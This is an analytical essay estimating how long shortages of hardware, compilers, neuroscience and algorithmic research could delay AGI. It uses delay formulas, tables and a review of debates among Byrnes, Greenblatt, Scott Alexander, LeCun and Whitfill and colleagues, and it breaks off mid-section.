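# Bottlenecks to AGI: how long hardware, compilers, neuroscience and algorithmic research could each delay it

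## What counts as a bottleneck and how to measure its delay

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do. Building one takes several inputs: chips, software that makes the chips run fast, learning algorithms, and perhaps an understanding of the brain. An input is a bottleneck if having plenty of it, with the other inputs unchanged, would make AGI arrive sooner. Forecasters disagree about which inputs are bottlenecks. Some think existing chips could already run AGI if anyone knew how to write it, which would make algorithmic research the only large bottleneck. Others think computing power determines when AGI will arrive, because better systems come from bigger training runs and more experiments.

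Hardware, as a possible bottleneck, includes AI chips and the data centers and electricity they need. Compilers and related tools translate a researcher's code into instructions for the chip, and bad ones leave expensive chips idle part of the time. Neuroscience might matter if engineers have to learn how the brain works before they can build a machine that learns as well as the brain does. Algorithmic research is the search for better ways for machines to learn. It makes up most of what the field calls capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more capable.

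Hardware, compilers, neuroscience and algorithmic research all came up in a 2022 discussion on LessWrong, a forum where people debate AI risk. The opening post, *Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position isn’t discussed more*, argued for doing capabilities research early, because it would go more slowly than in a future with more computing power and more neuroscience, and a slow approach to AGI leaves more time to make it safe. One commenter replied that this works only if something besides capabilities research is holding AGI back, and could find nothing large. The commenter thought better compilers for CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips, might be worth a few months at the time of writing and a few weeks a decade later. The commenter also counted neuroscience that helps people invent learning algorithms as capabilities research, and their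 best guess was that the hardware already existed. Checking these claims requires a way to convert a shortage into months or years of delay.

### Compute, algorithms and effective compute

The usual measure of computing power in AI is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks such figures, estimates that the largest training run of known size, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

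Laboratories also use compute to try out ideas. Epoch AI could compare three companies, OpenAI and the Chinese firms MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they prepared to list their shares. At all three, final training runs took only a minority of research and development compute. The boundary is a bit arbitrary, because Epoch AI counts as final only the run that produced the released version of a model, so a rehearsal, or "derisking run", counts as an experiment. A chip shortage can therefore limit both the size of the final model and the number of ideas that researchers can test before training it.

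Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. A writer for Epoch AI's newsletter prefers the term "software progress", since much of the gain may come from better training data. A method that reaches the same performance with half the compute has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying training compute by the gain from better algorithms.

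METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do on their own, defines growth in effective compute as how many times the older model's compute a team would have needed to match the newer model using algorithms from the older model's time. The team is assumed to have about three months to adapt those algorithms to the larger scale. If the newer model used twice the compute, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Researchers used to compare performance by how well models predict text, but that misses gains from later stages of training, such as those that teach a model to reason. METR settled for how a hypothetical panel of experts would judge the models' relative economic value.

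### Delay as a comparison of two dates

The delay from a shortage is how much later AGI arrives with the shortage than it would without it, everything else unchanged. Only one of these two arrival dates can ever happen, so the other has to come from a model that specifies what "without the shortage" means. A hardware delay looks much bigger compared with a world of unlimited free chips than with one in which chips keep improving at their recent pace. Deliberate pauses and regulation can also postpone AGI, but we don't count them as bottlenecks because they are decisions to hold an input back, not shortages of it.

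The delays found by removing one shortage at a time cannot be added to get the combined delay. Suppose the chips and the algorithm will each be ready in five years, and everything else in two. Having only one of them now would save no time, because the other would still take five years, so neither is a bottleneck when considered separately. Having both now would bring AGI three years sooner. Even a correct argument that removing one shortage would save no time therefore does not show that the shortage is harmless.

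### How fast effective compute grows

Converting lost compute into lost time requires a growth rate, G, which is the factor by which effective compute grows each year. A convenient value for G is 15, the product of 5x yearly growth in training compute and a 3x yearly gain from algorithms.

The 5x figure comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that covers frontier language models since 2020, and has a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. It is an average, and growth has been uneven. For example, GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's analysis of OpenAI's spending.

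The 3x stands on weaker ground. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted a statistical model to past systems and found that better algorithms doubled effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That works out at 2.7x a year, and anywhere from 1.8x to 6.3x across the interval. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that land close together, with halving times of 6 to 8 months, but others lie far off. The best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter is 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* has its number in the title. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.)

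The MIRI figure measures how much less compute later models need to reach a level that an earlier model reached. Part of this reduction can come from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. Distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities but doesn't produce a model better than the best existing one, and the date of AGI presumably depends on the best model. High catch-up figures may therefore overstate the G that matters here.

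Multiplying 5 by 3 also assumes that the two factors are independent, and they may well not be. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) raises the possibility that most of the algorithmic progress others have measured comes from growing compute budgets, more than from a steady supply of new inventions. If so, a slowdown in chips would also reduce the 3x. The product, 15, is therefore only a rough figure to calculate with.

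### A one-off loss of efficiency

Suppose that AGI needs R times as much effective compute as the best current models have. With growth by a factor of G each year, it arrives in ln R / ln G years, where ln is the natural logarithm. Now let something waste part of the compute, perhaps a poor compiler or a disappointing generation of chips, so that every training run needs f times as much as it should. The target moves from R to f × R, the wait becomes (ln R + ln f) / ln G, and the difference between the two waits is

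delay = ln f / ln G

The delay does not depend on R, so a one-off loss delays AGI by the same amount whether AGI is near or far. At G = 15, a twofold loss delays it by 0.26 years, or about 3 months, and a tenfold loss by 0.85 years, or about 10 months. Even permanently losing nine tenths of all training compute would delay AGI by less than a year, because effective compute grows fifteenfold in that time.

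Because of the logarithm, the answer also holds up fairly well when G is wrong:

| Yearly growth of compute | Yearly gain from algorithms | G | Cost of a 2x loss | Cost of a 10x loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 3x | 7.5 | 4.1 months | 13.7 months |
| 5x | 2x | 10 | 3.6 months | 12 months |
| 5x | 3x | 15 | 3.1 months | 10.2 months |
| 5x | 10x | 50 | 2.1 months | 7.1 months |
| 5x | 50x | 250 | 1.5 months | 5 months |

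The LessWrong commenter's guess about compilers falls under this case. At G = 15, a twofold loss causes a delay of three months, and a loss of about 17% causes a delay of three weeks. Most of the inefficiency would therefore have to disappear for the delay from bad compilers to fall from months to weeks over a decade. Faster growth alone could hardly shorten the delay that much, since effective compute would have to grow about 160,000-fold a year for a twofold loss to cause a delay of only three weeks.

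Waste can reduce the compute available for experiments as well as for final training runs. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) treats experimental compute as the only input that drives algorithmic progress. Under that assumption, halving all compute eventually delays everything, including algorithms, by the time compute takes to double. At 5x growth a year, that is ln 2 / ln 5 years, or about 5 months, where the simple formula gives 3. A tenfold loss would cause a delay of about 17 months, which is still far short of decades. These figures follow from the structure of the paper's model but do not appear in the paper.

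### Slower growth

A shortage can also leave current compute alone and slow its growth, and then the arithmetic gets much less forgiving. Let k be the fraction of the old growth rate that survives, counting growth in logarithms, so that k = 1/2 turns 15x a year into the square root of 15, or 3.9x a year. The wait rises from ln R / ln G to ln R / (k × ln G), and

delay = (1/k − 1) × ln R / ln G

This time the delay depends on R, the gain still needed. If R is 1,000x, progress at G = 15 takes about 2.6 years, and halving the logarithmic growth rate adds another 2.6. The same slowdown would add 10 months if R were 10x and 5.1 years if it were a millionfold. Because nobody knows R, we can't calculate the delay from the slowdown alone.

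The delay also depends on when the slowdown starts. If it starts a year from now, the first fifteenfold gain comes at full speed and the delay on a 1,000x target shrinks from 2.6 years to 1.6. This is partly why Whitfill and colleagues get longer delays for more distant milestones. In their scenario, compute growth slows only from about 2028, so less of the time needed to reach nearer milestones falls in the slow period.

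The delay also depends on what slows. Halving the growth of G assumes that compute and algorithms both lose half their speed. If only compute growth halves and algorithms keep improving at 3x a year, the delay on a 1,000x target is about 1.1 years, less than half as long. The disagreement over whether algorithmic progress depends on compute therefore matters, because a chip slowdown would cause more than twice the delay if it also halved the speed of algorithmic progress.

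Some of the growth in training compute has come from longer training runs, which can't keep lengthening indefinitely. Frontier training runs have lengthened by about 1.4x a year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects them to reach nine months around 2027, beyond which longer runs stop making economic sense. Without this lengthening, training compute would grow by about 3.6x a year instead of 5x. If developers did nothing to compensate, and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, a 1,000x target would arrive about 4 months late. Developers could well compensate, for instance by training on more chips.

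A bigger slowdown could follow once the leading laboratories use most of the world's AI chips. For now, their compute can grow faster than the world's supply because they can take a larger share of it. For example, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI warns that within a few years, compute at the top laboratories may depend more directly on total chip production. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing by only about 2.5x a year. If the laboratories' compute grew at that rate while algorithms still improved 3x a year, a 1,000x target would be delayed by a little under 11 months.

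Underestimating the growth rate in a forecast delays the predicted date, just as a real slowdown delays the actual one. Ajeya Cotra's "bioanchors" model, among the best-known attempts to date AGI, originally had a median of around 2050. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, the blogger Scott Alexander has argued that this may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated software progress. Even a modest error in a yearly rate compounds over a forecast that long.

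### A missing step

Some inputs are no use until they are complete. Half a data center trains nothing, and half of a crucial idea may be no better. Suppose that such a step takes D years, that work on it starts s years from now, and that everything else AGI needs will be ready T years from now. Then

delay = max(0, s + D − T)

A gigawatt-scale data center takes about 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch AI. If AGI needs one and everything else will be ready in three years, a company that starts building today causes no delay. Starting in two years would delay AGI by 1.1 years, and waiting until everything else is ready would delay it by the full 2.1. The length of a step is therefore the most it can delay AGI, as long as work on it starts by the time everything else is ready. Doing it in parallel with other work can reduce or eliminate the delay.

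The same goes for much longer steps. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI requires a finding about the brain that will take neuroscientists 20 years from today. If everything else is ready in 3 years, neuroscience delays AGI by 17 years. If everything else takes 25 years, neuroscience causes no delay, and making the finding in 10 years would not bring AGI any sooner.

This formula is the simplest but the hardest to use. A builder can estimate D for a data center from other data centers, but a discovery has no construction schedule, and T depends on every other input at once. A reply in *What are your thoughts on the argument that advancing capabilities could help make us safer?* objects to this kind of reasoning because it requires guessing which bottlenecks will bind, and in what order, for both safety and capabilities. In the reply's example, someone who worries that more neuroscience would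 shorten the last stretch before AGI could just as easily welcome it now because it would make that stretch begin sooner.

### What a hardware shortage could cost

Hardware can fall under any of these calculations, and the results differ greatly. The figures below start from G = 15. In the flat-spending rows, laboratories stop increasing their budgets, so compute grows only as fast as chip performance per dollar, which has grown 1.49x a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI.

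| What goes wrong | Delay to AGI |
|---|---|
| Every training run needs 20% more compute than expected | 3.5 weeks |
| AGI needs a new data center, and work on it starts early enough | none |
| AGI needs a new data center, and work on it starts only when all else is ready | 2.1 years |
| Flat spending, 1,000x to gain, algorithms keep improving 3x a year | 2.1 years |
| Flat spending, 1,000x to gain, algorithms slow in proportion to compute | 7.7 years |
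| Flat spending, 1,000,000x to gain, algorithms slow in proportion to compute | 15.5 years |

Everything in the table except the data center rows assumes that current methods will lead to AGI given enough effective compute. Someone who thinks AGI requires an undiscovered algorithm would put far smaller numbers in most rows, and perhaps zeros throughout, because compute would keep growing during the search. If training compute grew 5x a year, a five-year search would end with about 3,000 times as much as at the start, so a 20% loss, or even a tenfold one, might cause no delay.

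Algorithmic research could also be either kind of bottleneck. If present methods lead to AGI, it contributes a yearly factor of perhaps 3 or 10, and a slump in research causes delay as any slower growth would. If present methods would fail at any scale, it is a missing step with an unknown D, which we cannot estimate from any growth rate.

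## The view that algorithmic research is the only large bottleneck

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AGI safety and studies how the brain learns, wrote in a LessWrong comment that he could find no large bottleneck to AGI besides capabilities research. He was objecting to the proposal that people who care about safety should do capabilities research early so that AGI arrives gradually.

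### Why a gradual arrival needs a second bottleneck

If AGI lacks only an algorithm, extra research that finds the algorithm N years sooner makes everything after the discovery happen N years earlier, at the same pace as before. Safety researchers lose those N years. Byrnes compared this to having them all hibernate for N years and then resume work. He agreed that some safety work has to wait until AGI is closer, but he thought other work was already useful, so the hibernation would be a pure loss.

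Early research does make the arrival of AGI more gradual if the algorithm also needs more chips than anyone can afford, and chips get cheaper at a rate that doesn't depend on the research. Someone who finds the algorithm early gets a weak or very expensive AGI that improves as chips do, and safety researchers can study it in the meantime. If the algorithm is found only once chips are plentiful, the first AGI is already powerful.

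Byrnes granted that the proposal might do good in such a world, but he would have been surprised if it did. He thinks the most valuable safety work helps people decide which AGI research anyone should do, and that such advice is worthless once others have finished the wrong research.

### Byrnes's verdict on each candidate

Byrnes guessed that the chips for AGI already exist and only the algorithm is missing, a state known as a hardware overhang. He went further and guessed that quite modest amounts of money and chips should be enough for superhuman AGI once someone finds the algorithm. He added that not everyone agrees with him.

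He counted neuroscience as capabilities research only to the extent that it helps people invent learning algorithms for AGI, and he thinks some other neuroscience mainly helps safety. His example of a small bottleneck was the need for better compilers, which would delay AGI by a few months at most. He could see nothing apart from capabilities research that would add years or decades.

Nearly all the risk in this position comes from hardware. Byrnes could be badly wrong about compilers and still be right overall, because at the growth rates used earlier, even a tenfold loss of efficiency would cause a delay of only about ten months. But if the finished algorithm needed a thousand times more training compute than anyone had, developers would wait more than four years for enough compute, even if the supply grew 5x a year.

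### An undiscovered core of intelligence

Three years later, Byrnes set out the wider theory behind these guesses in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered and that large language models don't have. His main evidence that it exists is the human brain. People can found a company and build it up to a billion dollars of yearly revenue without a smarter being keeping them on track. Byrnes wrote that existing AIs were nowhere near doing this, and he expects language models never will, whatever training and tools developers add. In his view, developers are making up for the missing core with enormous amounts of computing power and engineering.

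He thinks they would need little of either with the right algorithm. He guesses that human-level AGI could train and run on something like one consumer gaming GPU. His estimate of the research effort is also unusually low. Once the new kind of AI first does something impressive that points toward AGI, such as helping with AI research, he expects it to take 0 to 30 more person-years of work to reach superintelligence. By superintelligence he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every domain. By his account, *AI 2027*, a forecast scenario, puts the same gap at millions of person-years. He expects crossing it to take about two calendar years at most, and he wouldn't rule out a single training run doing so within a week.

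Byrnes bases this estimate on a difference in how language models and brain-like systems learn. He says language models get their abilities almost entirely by imitating human text, which makes them useful quickly but gives them no clear way to go beyond what people already know. He expects a brain-like system to develop more like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself. It takes a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human, but very little more to get it well beyond that. Most of the research on brain-like AGI would therefore happen before outsiders had any reason to notice it.

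Finding the algorithm would therefore take up nearly all of the remaining time. Byrnes estimates that superintelligence is "probably 5 to 25 years" away as of mid-2025, but says that nobody knows. In defense of the low end, he points out that language models went from not existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, even though developers had to build huge data centers and train a large pool of experts along the way. He doesn't go below five years because of his own impression of where researchers are and how fast they are moving.

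Byrnes would expect superintelligence within about two years if developers had the algorithm now, but he expects a wait of 5 to 25 years without it. By his estimates, the missing algorithm delays AGI by 3 to 25 years, and plentiful chips would save almost no time.

Byrnes also holds the unusual view that the pace of progress toward AGI depends on researchers who play with toy models and publish what they find, not on the companies with the biggest data centers. If so, halving the budgets of the leading laboratories might not delay AGI at all, while doubling the number of people working on toy models could bring it years closer. He hopes these researchers keep failing until someone has a much better plan for making brain-like AGI safe.

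### Others who think new ideas are missing

Yann LeCun, a founder of modern deep learning, left Meta to pursue a different approach at his own company, AMI Labs. By July 2026 he was calling language models a dead end (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). He repeated the point in Paris that September and proposed an architecture called JEPA instead (Alliancy, *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”*, 2026). While a language model learns to predict the next word, JEPA is supposed to build an internal representation of its surroundings, a "world model", and use it to predict how they will change.

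In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun used driving to explain what he thinks AI is missing, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) reported in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He said any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself under all conditions. He concluded that language is easy for machines and the real world is hard.

LeCun and Byrnes agree that language models are the wrong algorithm, but on little else. LeCun already has a candidate to replace them, whereas Byrnes thinks the key idea is still undiscovered. LeCun's examples come from the physical world. Byrnes cares more about whether an AI can work out unfamiliar things for itself over a long project, and expects that an AI with this ability would also learn robotics. They disagree most about safety. LeCun is not worried about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather'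 Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*), while Byrnes regards the search for a successor to language models as the most dangerous research in AI.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is closer to Byrnes. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he cited Byrnes with approval and argued that companies outside software were getting little value from AI because the models lacked the necessary abilities, not because new technology spreads slowly. He expected AGI "in the next decade or two". The blogger auryth, in *Beyond scaling*, quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as calling the present "the age of research". That puts ideas ahead of scale, but the new ideas could still need a great deal of computing power. A world model that learned from video, for example, might need more than a language model does. Someone can therefore reject language models without sharing Byrnes's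 view of hardware.

### Is the claim true by definition?

Byrnes's treatment of neuroscience looks like a way to make his claim true by definition. If any discovery that helps people find the algorithm counts as capabilities research, no discovery can be a separate bottleneck.

Byrnes's definition rules out only counterexamples from science, so this complaint applies to just part of the claim. The claim still implies that chips, electricity and compilers are not holding AGI back by years, and it could be wrong about any of them.

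Many neuroscientists study the brain to treat disease or out of curiosity, and they would continue at much the same pace if every AI company closed. If AGI needs a finding that they will make in 15 years, adding machine-learning researchers today wouldn't speed up that finding, though it could mean that the other parts of the algorithm were ready when it came. This is the sort of independent input the opening post was looking for. Someone who defines capabilities research by its purpose, as research meant to make AI more able, would call neuroscience a separate bottleneck. Byrnes would not, because he defines capabilities research by its effect, which obscures how independent the neuroscience is.

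A similar issue affects the figure of 0 to 30 person-years. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* suggested that the brain might depend on some 20 separate innovations, each hard to discover. Because evolution works by small steps, each must have been useful when it appeared, so researchers might find a few, build something that looks like early AGI, and still face years of work on the rest. Byrnes replied that a system with only some of the parts wouldn't impress anyone, because it would do nothing that language models can't already do. Another commenter compared the task to copying a modern steam engine piece by piece, which may produce nothing that runs until the last piece is in.

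The reply is reasonable, but it makes the estimate depend on how good language models are. As they improve, a new kind of AI has to do more to impress anyone, which leaves less work between that point and superintelligence. Progress in language models could therefore shrink the gap to 30 person-years without reducing the total research effort, so the low figure is much better evidence that superintelligence would arrive suddenly than that it would arrive soon.

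### Would researchers have found it already?

Companies have spent billions of dollars on AI, and a simple algorithm that beat everything else would be worth a fortune. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher known for predicting gradual progress, has made a similar argument against sudden jumps. Byrnes concedes that inventions with huge profit potential rarely appear many years after they became possible, but he lists some exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025.

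These are weak precedents, since hardly anyone had been looking for a better suitcase. Byrnes's mathematical examples are more relevant. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, has long resisted proof despite a million-dollar prize, though nobody knows whether its proof is simple. His example of an idea that was both simple and slow to arrive is causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations. He says it confused people for decades until Judea Pearl and others found an elegant framework.

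Some research provides evidence against this view. One critic of the essay noted that several alternatives to the transformer, the network design behind most language models, perform about as well as it does but not much better, including RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba. If quite different designs perform about equally well, perhaps there is no better design to find, and most gains come from scale. Another commenter replied that the whole approach might share a limit. The alternatives mostly learn the same task, predicting text, so their results are weaker evidence about what a system that learned in a different way could do.

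The best defense of the claim that an undiscovered algorithm exists is that it is hard to find. Byrnes himself says that people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to work out how the cortex learns, and have produced only toy models. The more such efforts have failed, the easier it is to believe that the algorithm exists and nobody has found it, but the longer one should also expect to wait for it.

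### What happens after the first success

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, accepts that a new paradigm may come but doubts it would need so little compute at first. In his comments on the essay, he argued that people usually build a poor version of a technology before a good one. He expects the first version of a brain-like algorithm to need perhaps a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime. He thinks a rich company would run it on a huge cluster, probably combined with a language model, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

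Greenblatt also drew a different lesson from AlphaZero. He estimates that each tenfold increase in compute raised its skill by 2 to 4 standard deviations, relative to human Go players. Going from a skilled human to a strongly superhuman player would then take about 30 to 300 times more compute, or 1.3 to 2.1 years if developers had no spare chips and effective compute grew 15x a year. For AI in general, he expects something more like 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. At that rate, the same improvement of about 5.5 standard deviations would take nearly 40,000 times more compute, or 3.9 years of growth. He acknowledges that data centers left over from language models could shorten these waits.

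On this account, the missing algorithm is still a large bottleneck, but once someone finds it, computing power could become another. Byrnes replies that progress after the first success would be slow only if some problem were slow to fix, and he can't see what that problem would be. Greenblatt suggests it could be the algorithm's efficiency. Byrnes expects researchers to solve that quickly too, because once they understood the brain in outline, they could look up the remaining tricks in some 100,000 existing neuroscience papers.

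Researchers have spent years making language models more efficient, which is a precedent for slow improvement. In a note added to the essay in July 2026, Byrnes points to his own study of those gains, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He thinks people exaggerate the long series of small improvements, and that the real ones come largely from language models' dependence on huge amounts of data and compute, which a brain-like system would not share. This would follow if he is right about how little compute such a system needs, but Greenblatt disputes that, so the argument gives him little reason to change his mind.

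### Does needing a new paradigm mean a long wait?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that AGI isn't necessarily far away even if language models fail. People who expect them to fail often conclude that it must be, but he argues that this doesn't follow even if one accepts all their other beliefs.

Alexander asks how far back researchers would have to go. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one. LeCun would keep deep learning and drop language models, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus would combine insights from deep learning with something else. Alexander then applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the expected wait for the next breakthrough is about as long as the time since the last one. The transformer is nine years old, so by this rule an advance of that size has an even chance of arriving within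 the next nine years.

The rule's usual formula gives a chance of x / (a + x) that the next such advance will come within x years, where a is the number of years since the last one. This reproduces Alexander's figures of a 25% chance of an advance as big as the transformer within three years, and of one as big as deep learning within five. The table adds the later dates and a row for the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network also on Alexander's list of landmarks.

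| An advance as big as | Years since | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| The multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

The left side of the table supports Alexander, but the right side is a reason for caution in using the rule for planning. The rule gives a 25% chance of an advance as large as the transformer within three years, and a 25% chance of waiting more than 27. It gives Byrnes's window of 5 to 25 years a probability of only about 38%. It also estimates the wait for the next advance of a given size, whether or not that advance leads to AGI, and AGI might need two or three of them. Alexander regards the rule as an upper bound on the wait, because the number of AI researchers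 has grown so fast and AI will soon contribute to the work too. He may well be right, but nobody has measured how much adding researchers speeds up the search for an undiscovered idea.

Alexander also argues that the leading laboratories have no reason to risk money on anything else as long as bigger language models keep getting better. If progress stalls, he expects a few months of confusion while they try paradigms that people have already proposed. He then expects one to work and progress to resume from where it stopped. He doesn't think the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT imply a similar delay, because developers spent most of that time scaling up and the big computers now exist.

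If he is right, algorithmic research would delay AGI by only months, even if AGI needs a new paradigm. But he assumes that a workable proposal already exists. Byrnes thinks the field has toy models but doesn't understand how the cortex works, and a laboratory can't scale up an idea nobody has had. More money would attract more people to the search, but the timing of the discovery would still be unpredictable.

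One reader of Byrnes's essay argued more bluntly that if language models fizzle out, there is no compelling reason to expect a better paradigm within 5 or 10 years, since neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's algorithm. Another commenter answered that researchers can now afford experiments they couldn't before. This commenter roughly estimated that a training run with as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 in 2030, and put the chance of AGI within a decade at around 20% even if current progress fizzled. Cheaper experiments are a good reason to expect a shorter wait, but they count against Byrnes's view because they make finding the algorithm depend partly on cheap chips.

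### What language models achieved in 2026

All of this matters less if language models turn out to be enough. Byrnes says they will not scale to superintelligence, "not soon, not ever". He didn't argue for this in *Foom & Doom 1* and expected everyone to find out quite soon. At the time, Greenblatt guessed that if AGI came before 2035, there was about a 65% chance that language models would have got there more or less by scaling.

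Evidence since then has made Byrnes's position harder to defend. Language models have produced new results in research mathematics, including on the unit distance conjecture, a problem about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. In 2025 Byrnes had expected them to remain ordinary research aids, like a programmer's code editor or Google, but no search engine has produced a new mathematical result.

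Byrnes still thinks the core is missing. He points out that mathematicians could follow the new results quickly using concepts they already had, whereas a teenager learning the most advanced number theory needs years to build up a whole structure of new concepts. On his account, language models absorbed that structure from human writing, and trial-and-error training then adjusted it slightly. AlphaZero, by contrast, built its own knowledge from nothing, and in training runs of about 72 hours it surpassed what chess and Go players had learned over centuries. Byrnes sees no language model doing anything similar in mathematics or science.

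His critics reply that human discoveries also tend to combine a small new idea with many old ones. A small adjustment can matter a lot if it changes how a model reasons. They also doubt that AlphaZero is a fair standard, since Go has fixed rules, a clear winner and unlimited practice, and most sciences have none of these. A new theorem that experts can follow in a week is therefore consistent with both views.

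A language model would count against Byrnes's view if it developed a body of concepts so unfamiliar that experts needed years to learn it, or if it ran a company for years without help. He admits that he finds it tricky to turn the limit he has in mind into concrete predictions. He is confident that language models will never take science and technology centuries beyond the present, but a vast range of lesser achievements would neither confirm nor refute his view. LeCun's position is also hard to test, though less so. In Seoul he granted that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, and attributed this to how predictable the sequences in those fields are.

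One weakness Byrnes names is in continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience on the job, as people do. He thinks a model can't acquire this ability by imitating people who have it. Laboratories normally stop changing a model's internal settings before they release it, so it keeps no lasting memory of what it does afterward unless someone saves that separately. It is unclear whether they could remove this limit, because they replace their models every few months and have had little commercial reason to try.

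Even if language models lack the core, they might help find it. Byrnes expects them to play no bigger part in the discovery than other research tools, and says he isn't sure he would care if they did, because he worries about the period after the discovery. But their role matters a great deal for the date of AGI. If thousands of copies of a language model can test new learning algorithms, the search goes faster with more chips, so a chip shortage would delay the algorithm too.

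## The view that computing power sets the date

The opposing view is that computing power sets the date of AGI, mainly because laboratories find better algorithms largely by running experiments, which require chips. Models have also become more capable as training compute has grown. If compute grows more slowly, developers gain less from bigger training runs and take longer to find better algorithms.

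Most research compute already goes into searching for better models and methods. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that the final training runs of its released models accounted for 9.6% of it. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. Chips tend to sit idle more during experiments than during final runs, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending.

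If good ideas were scarce and cheap to test, the split would probably be reversed. Byrnes could answer that it reflects only the cost of improving language models, which he considers the wrong kind of AI.

### How a compute slowdown would slow algorithms

Whitfill and colleagues turned the argument into a small mathematical model. They forecast the time horizon, METR's measure of the length of tasks AI systems can complete on their own. An AI system with a one-hour horizon at 50% reliability succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, which is growth of about 3.3x a year. OpenAI's research compute grew at nearly the same rate.

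The model has two equations. In the first, the horizon Y depends only on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, A:

Y = F(A × C)

The second describes how algorithms improve. It comes from a standard economic model of how research produces ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here dA/dt is the speed at which A rises and E is experimental compute. The number λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. With a fixed number of chips for experiments, A would keep rising, but by a smaller percentage each year. Steady percentage gains require more and more experimental compute. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth of A settles at

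growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

with both growth rates counted in logarithms. If λ/β were 1, for example, a tenfold increase in experimental compute would eventually make algorithms ten times as efficient.

The remaining step is to find the shape of F. Both the horizon and compute have grown at constant rates, and in this model that can happen only if F is a power law, so that Y rises in proportion to (A × C)^γ for some constant γ. If laboratories also divide their compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, then

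growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

The growth of compute is the only term on the right-hand side that varies, so halving it halves the growth of the horizon. Algorithmic progress can't make up for the slower growth in compute because it slows by the same proportion. It takes some months to settle at its new rate, but Whitfill and colleagues ignore this lag because it is short compared with the delays they find.

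### A check on Llama and Qwen

The first equation predicts that among models that use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They measured Llama's horizons directly, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred Qwen's from benchmark scores.

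A single slope for both families fitted the 30 data points well, with an R² of 0.91 (1 would be a perfect fit). The trend flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the larger models with less data per parameter. Correcting for this raised the R² to 0.95. The ratio of data to parameters has probably stayed closer to constant among the models METR measures.

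The corrected slope is about 0.45, so ten times more training compute lengthens the horizon about 2.8 times if the algorithms stay the same. For the horizon to grow 3.3x a year, effective compute would have to grow about 14x a year, close to the 15x used earlier. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms increase effective compute 3.5x a year, with a 95% interval from about 2x to 37x. Their estimate includes gains from the later stages of training, which older estimates missed.

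The check covers only two families, and Whitfill and colleagues don't call the result decisive. A bigger limitation is that the check holds algorithms fixed. It supports the claim that more training compute gives longer horizons, which few people dispute, but it can't show whether algorithms improve more slowly when experimental compute grows more slowly. The long delays depend heavily on that second claim, which remains an assumption here.

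### The delays under OpenAI's spending plans

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported in the press in September 2025. They assumed that chips would keep getting cheaper at the 2018–2025 rate and that spending after 2030 would keep growing at the rate projected for the final year. In the resulting forecast, compute grows at roughly its old rate until about 2028 and then slows, which delays a one-month horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033.

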